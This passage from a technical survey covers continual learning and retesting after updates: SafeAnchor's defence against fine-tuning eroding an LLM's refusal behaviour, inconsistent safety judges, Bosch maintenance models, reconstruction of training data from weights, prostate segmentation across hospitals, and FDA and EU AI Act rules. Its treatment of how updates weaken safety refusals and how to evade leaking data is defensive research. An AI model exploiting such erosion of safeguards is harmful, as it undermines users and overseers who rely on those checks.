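Since tests of the new skill miss these changes, a developer has to test safety separately each time. Guo, Wu and Yiu built this into SafeAnchor. Before each update, the system uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in parameter space that matter most to safety. If the columns of $V$ are those directions and $g$ is the change that the new task calls for, the model makes only the change

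$$\tilde g = g - VV^{\top}g,$$

which removes all of the movement along them. The actual method relaxes this where safety matters less. A distillation penalty on the safety examples adds further protection.

After each update, the system tests the model on 200 harmful requests. If the refusal rate has fallen by more than 5% of its starting value, the model trains for 200 more steps on a mixture of safety examples and new data. The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on medicine, law and code.

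| Method | Safety score | Average score on the three subjects |
|---|---|---|
| No updates | 91.4 | 38.2 |
| Plain training | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 52.1 | 59.4 |
| 10% safety examples in each update | 64.8 | 60.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

SafeAnchor scored 1.3 points lower than plain training on the three subjects and made each training step about 18% slower. The repair step ran only three times in 15 updates, so most of the protection must have come from the constraints during training. The requests used for the check and for part of the final score came from HarmBench, so the score may be less informative about other kinds of harmful request.

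The result of a retest also depends on how the developer runs it. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) shows that conclusions about the same kind of update can change with the test requests and the judge. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the same answers received very different misalignment scores under another judge or threshold. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found surprisingly large differences in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the training set-up. A developer who repeats an update with slightly different settings therefore can't rely on the earlier test.

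## Updating systems in use: Bosch machines and hospital scanners

Software that monitors factory machines or reads medical scans also needs regular updates, and new tests after each one. Its inputs change when, for example, a factory starts making a new product or a hospital buys a different scanner, but the correct answers mostly stay the same. A worn tool needs replacing whichever part it cuts, and the outline of a prostate doesn't depend on who built the scanner.

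### Twenty-five product configurations at Bosch

Predictive maintenance uses sensor readings to forecast when a machine will need repair. A model can quickly fail at this if nobody updates it. Slides for a talk, published on erikjohannes.no (2023), describe a model trained on older data from computer-controlled machining at Bosch. The researchers split the data into five periods and scored the model by $F_1$, as in the Wikipedia test, but here $P$ is the share of alarms that were correct and $R$ is the share of real faults that the model caught. The model scored 0.891 on the first period and between 0.025 and 0.489 on the later ones. A similar model for piston-rod manufacturing had an $R^2$ of 0.539 on the first period and a negative $R^2$ on the second.

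Feuerriegel studied the alternative, which is to keep updating the model as new product configurations enter production. Bosch's machines generate too much sensor data for the company to store all of it and retrain from scratch each time. Feuerriegel combined continual learning with robust optimisation, which looks for the choice that does best under the worst conditions in a given range. The baselines included:

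- plain fine-tuning
- domain adaptation, which adjusts a model to a new kind of input
- online learning, which updates a model as observations arrive
- a separate model for each configuration.

Continual learning predicted better than the baselines and lowered the cost-related indicators by more than 40%.

Cost is a better measure than accuracy here because the two kinds of mistake cost different amounts. If a missed failure costs €1,000 and an unnecessary inspection costs €100, a model that misses two failures and raises ten false alarms costs €3,000. Another that misses five failures and raises two false alarms makes fewer mistakes but costs €5,200.

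The comparison with separate models is the most informative part of the result because separate models can't forget. To beat them, a continual learner has to use what it learned from some configurations to predict better on others. Such transfer is plausible in a factory, where a new configuration may have few recorded failures while similar, older ones have many.

The setting is also favourable, because the model answers the same question about every configuration, the products come from one company, and the model trains on data from each configuration in turn. Feuerriegel describes the problem as domain-incremental, so the model presumably doesn't receive the configuration at prediction time. But a factory normally knows what it is making, so it could pick the matching model if separate models worked better. The gains are for new configurations and earlier ones still in operation, all of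 which the model has trained on, so they don't show how well it would predict for a 26th configuration before seeing any data from it.

*InCLAD* (2026), a benchmark for systems that spot defects in photographs of products, shows that performance depends on both the order of the tasks and the type of detector. Its tasks leave out some changes that happen on real production lines, such as new inspection cameras and new quality standards. A new camera is a domain shift, but a stricter quality standard is a concept change, because a scratch that used to pass is now a defect.

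### Recovering old data from the weights

A company that can't store its old sensor data may still be able to recover something like it. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) introduced ReCL, a method that reconstructs old training examples from the trained network and replays them.

The method relies on a mathematical result about how networks learn to classify. As training continues, the weights of certain networks approach a state in which they are roughly a weighted sum of gradients, one for each training example. The gradient for an example records how strongly the network's output on it responds to each weight. Before each new task, ReCL does the following:

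1. It creates as many candidate examples as there were old training examples, fills them with random noise and divides the old classes evenly among them.
2. It adjusts the candidates $x_i$ and their scaling factors $\lambda_i$ to minimise

$$\Big\lVert\, \theta - \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i) \Big\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta$ holds the network's current weights, $\Phi$ is its output and $m$ is the number of candidates. Two smaller penalties keep the scaling factors above a minimum and the pixel values within their normal range.

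3. It mixes the finished candidates with the new task's data and trains as usual.

For example, in the two-weight model $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient with respect to the weights is the input, $(x_1, x_2)$. If the old weights are (1, 0), a single candidate at the old input, (1, 0), with a scaling factor of 1 brings the loss to zero. But the pair (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5), each with a factor of 0.5, also brings it to zero. In a large network, every weight adds a condition that the candidates have to meet, so fewer wrong sets of candidates should bring the loss to zero.

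Janetzky and colleagues added ReCL to six existing methods, including elastic weight consolidation, replay and Learning without Forgetting, and the combined versions outperformed the originals. In an extended study, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) found large gains on data from a precision-machining process at Bosch and on streaming data from its machines. The theory behind ReCL covers only networks without features such as dropout or bias terms (constants added in each layer), which many modern networks have. The reconstructed examples at best resemble the old training data, so they share replay's weakness on altered inputs.

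### One prostate model for several hospitals

Hospitals face a stricter version of the storage problem. Privacy rules may tie scans to particular servers, or allow a developer to use them only for a limited time. In *What is Wrong with Continual Learning in Medical Image Segmentation?*, Gonzalez, Sakas and Mukhopadhyay (2020) tested whether a single network could learn from one such source of scans after another. The network had to segment the prostate on magnetic resonance scans, which means marking the parts of each image that belong to it.

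The researchers used a public set of 32 scans from Radboud University in the Netherlands and two sets of their own, of 27 and 109 scans, both from the same model of scanner. For the set of 27, the radiographers had used an endorectal coil, a receiver placed inside the patient's body that changes how the image looks. The researchers trained the network on the three sets in all six possible orders and held back 35% of each set for testing.

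They scored the results with the Dice coefficient. If $A$ is the region that the network marks and $B$ is the region that a human expert marked, then

$$\mathrm{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|},$$

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. If the network marks 100 pixels, the expert marks 120 and they share 88, the score is 176/220 = 0.8.

The table compares two continual learning methods against a separate model for each source. "Known" means the researchers told the system which source a scan came from. In that case, each continual learning method had separate final layers for each source.

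| Method | Source of the scan | Public set | Own scans, with coil | Own scans, without coil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation | Known | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | Not used | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Known | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Learning without Forgetting | Not used | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| Separate models | Known | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
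| Separate models | Inferred from the image | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.68 |

Both methods reduced forgetting compared with plain sequential training, but separate models did better on every set. Gonzalez and colleagues also found that both methods performed worse when all the sources shared one set of parameters. They conclude that the separate final layers often did more to prevent forgetting than the continual learning method itself.

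To infer a scan's source, the system used one small network per source, each trained to compress and reconstruct that source's images. It picked the source whose network reconstructed the scan with the smallest error. The system was right for every scan in two of the sets and 95% of those in the third, so identifying the domain was even easier here than on DomainNet.

Gonzalez and colleagues argue that developers should compare every continual learning method with training a separate model for each source, because clinics rarely lack storage space. In their view, a method is worth using only if later data improves the model on earlier sources. Separate models can't provide that benefit, because each one stops learning when the next begins. The two methods in the table didn't provide it either.

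The Bosch result supports the opposite conclusion, and differences between the two studies are enough to explain it. Bosch had 25 configurations of related products, while the prostate study had three sources that the researchers chose for being very different. Two older methods that store no examples are also a weak test of continual learning. Gonzalez and colleagues started each separate model from the weights of the previous one, so it inherited some knowledge from earlier sources and would be harder to beat than a model that starts from random weights.

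Some of the errors on the public set would worry a doctor more than the averages suggest. The prostate is a single connected organ, but both continual learning methods marked several disconnected regions, some far from the prostate. The prostate takes up a small area in the centre of the image in the public set and a much larger area in the other two sets.

*Reliability-Aware and Anatomy-Preserving Replay for Continual Echocardiographic Segmentation* (2026) describes several later attempts to use replay with medical scans. One, GarDA, reduces the need to store patient data by generating images that look like earlier hospitals' scans, although errors in these images can affect what the model retains. Another sorts real scans by visual style and stores a varied selection, which reduced forgetting on heart scans from several manufacturers' machines.

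Deleting the scans doesn't necessarily protect patients' privacy. Gonzalez and colleagues warn that a generative model might hold enough information for someone to recover the original data. The same concern may apply to ordinary classifiers, because ReCL extracts approximate training examples from their weights. A hospital that shares only a model could therefore expose patient data unintentionally.

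### Hospitals the model has never seen

A developer who sells segmentation software to a new hospital needs to know how well it will work there without local training. *SegReg* (2026) measures this by training nnU-Net, a widely used segmentation network, on scans from one source and testing it on scans from others. One version of the training added a penalty that gives the network's internal representation a more regular structure.

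A network trained on the public prostate scans from the collection that Gonzalez and colleagues used scored 10.2 out of 100 on the I2CVB prostate dataset. With the penalty, it scored 48.5, which is still poor for an organ outline. This gain was unusually large, as the average improvement on prostate scans was 8.4 points. The network had trained on only one source, so forgetting did not contribute to the original failure.

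The study also compared the penalty with elastic weight consolidation and other continual learning methods. It reported the Dice score, backward transfer and forward transfer. Forward transfer usually means a model's score on a source before it trains on that source, compared with a reference model's score. Together, the three measures cover old, new and unseen sites.

### What a manufacturer has to specify and retest

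The FDA can approve planned updates to a medical device in advance through a predetermined change control plan. It issued the first version of its current guidance on these plans in December 2024, then revised it after public comments and reissued it in August 2025 (National Law Review, *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, 2025). The guidance applies to all three main routes to the US market, including the one for the highest-risk devices. It also describes which kinds of modification suit a plan (Ropes & Gray, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans*, 2024), so a plan doesn't cover every change a manufacturer might want to make.

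The FDA recommends that a plan have three parts. The last column shows what a maker of prostate software might write in each.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Planned modifications | The changes that the manufacturer intends to make | Retrain the network on scans from each new hospital |
| Methodology | How the manufacturer will develop, validate and release each change | Which scans to collect, how to train, and the lowest acceptable Dice score on each hospital's test set |
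| Impact assessment | The effects of the changes | Better outlines at the new hospital, against the risk of worse ones at earlier hospitals |

The test in the middle row can miss a gradual decline, depending on how the manufacturer sets it. If each new version may score up to one Dice point below the previous one, ten updates could lower the score by ten points without any version failing the test. Comparing every version with the first approved one would prevent this.

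A small test set can also miss failures. Gonzalez and colleagues had about 38 test scans in their largest set and about 11 in the public one. If a new version fails badly on 5% of all scans, the chance that 38 test scans include no such failure is about one in seven, since $0.95^{38} \approx 0.14$. With 11 scans, the chance is more than half.

The European Union's AI Act takes a similar approach. It requires a conformity assessment, a check against the law's requirements, before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification". It exempts systems that continue to learn after release if the company determined the changes to the system and its performance in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128*,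 which explains the law's intent, lists changes of operating system, software architecture or intended purpose as examples that call for a new assessment.

A company can determine its update procedure in advance more easily than the resulting performance. It can promise to retrain its software whenever a hospital joins, but it may not know which hospital will join next. In the prostate study, the Dice scores of the two continual learning methods typically varied by 0.05 to 0.1 depending on the order of the sources, while those of the separate models varied by less than 0.02.

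Separate models would also simplify retesting. If each new hospital gets its own model and the others stay frozen, the test results for the existing hospitals remain valid. The manufacturer would still have to retest the part of the system that chooses between models, because each new model is another one it could choose by mistake.

Article 15 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. For systems that continue to learn, it adds a requirement about feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a busy radiologist might accept the software's slightly wrong outline without correcting it. If that outline becomes training data, the next version learns the mistake as correct. Testing against outlines from the same software would not reveal the problem.

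An update can also affect software made by a different company. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the European think tank CERRE, includes the case of a modified medical device that works with other AI systems. If one program outlines an organ and another estimates a tumour's volume from the outline, retraining the first changes the inputs of the second, which then undergoes a domain shift even though nobody has modified it.

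These rules don't apply to every product. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which shows amendments to the Act, lists the few articles that apply directly to products under one group of existing EU laws. Articles 15 and 43 are not among them, so a company has to check which product law covers its learning system.

### Inputs outside the original tests

The retests in a change control plan measure a new version on scans that the manufacturer chose, so they may not detect a loss on other scans. Tests of Pi0 in the original scenes likewise failed to detect most of what it had lost in altered scenes. A manufacturer could account for this risk in its plan by keeping scans from a few hospitals out of training and testing every version on them. A drop in the score on those scans from one version to the next would be a warning, even if scores for the training hospitals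 held steady.

Another recital of the EU's AI Act, quoted on artificialintelligenceact.eu, says that all providers of high-risk systems should have a way to monitor them once they are on the market, partly to deal more quickly with risks from systems that continue to learn. Where relevant, the monitoring should include how the system interacts with other devices and software.

Monitoring works best when someone checks the software's answers. In a hospital, an expert can outline the organ on a sample of recent scans, which takes time but measures the error directly. Quicker checks catch only some problems. The networks that identify a scan's source could also raise an alarm when none of them reconstructs the scan well, since it then probably comes from an unfamiliar machine. Like the monitor for TabPFN, this alarm would respond to changed inputs whether or not the answers were wrong.

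Another check uses anatomy and needs no expert. Software can count the regions in each outline and flag any prostate that comes in several pieces. This would have caught many of the errors that Gonzalez and colleagues illustrated, but it would miss a single-piece outline in the wrong place.
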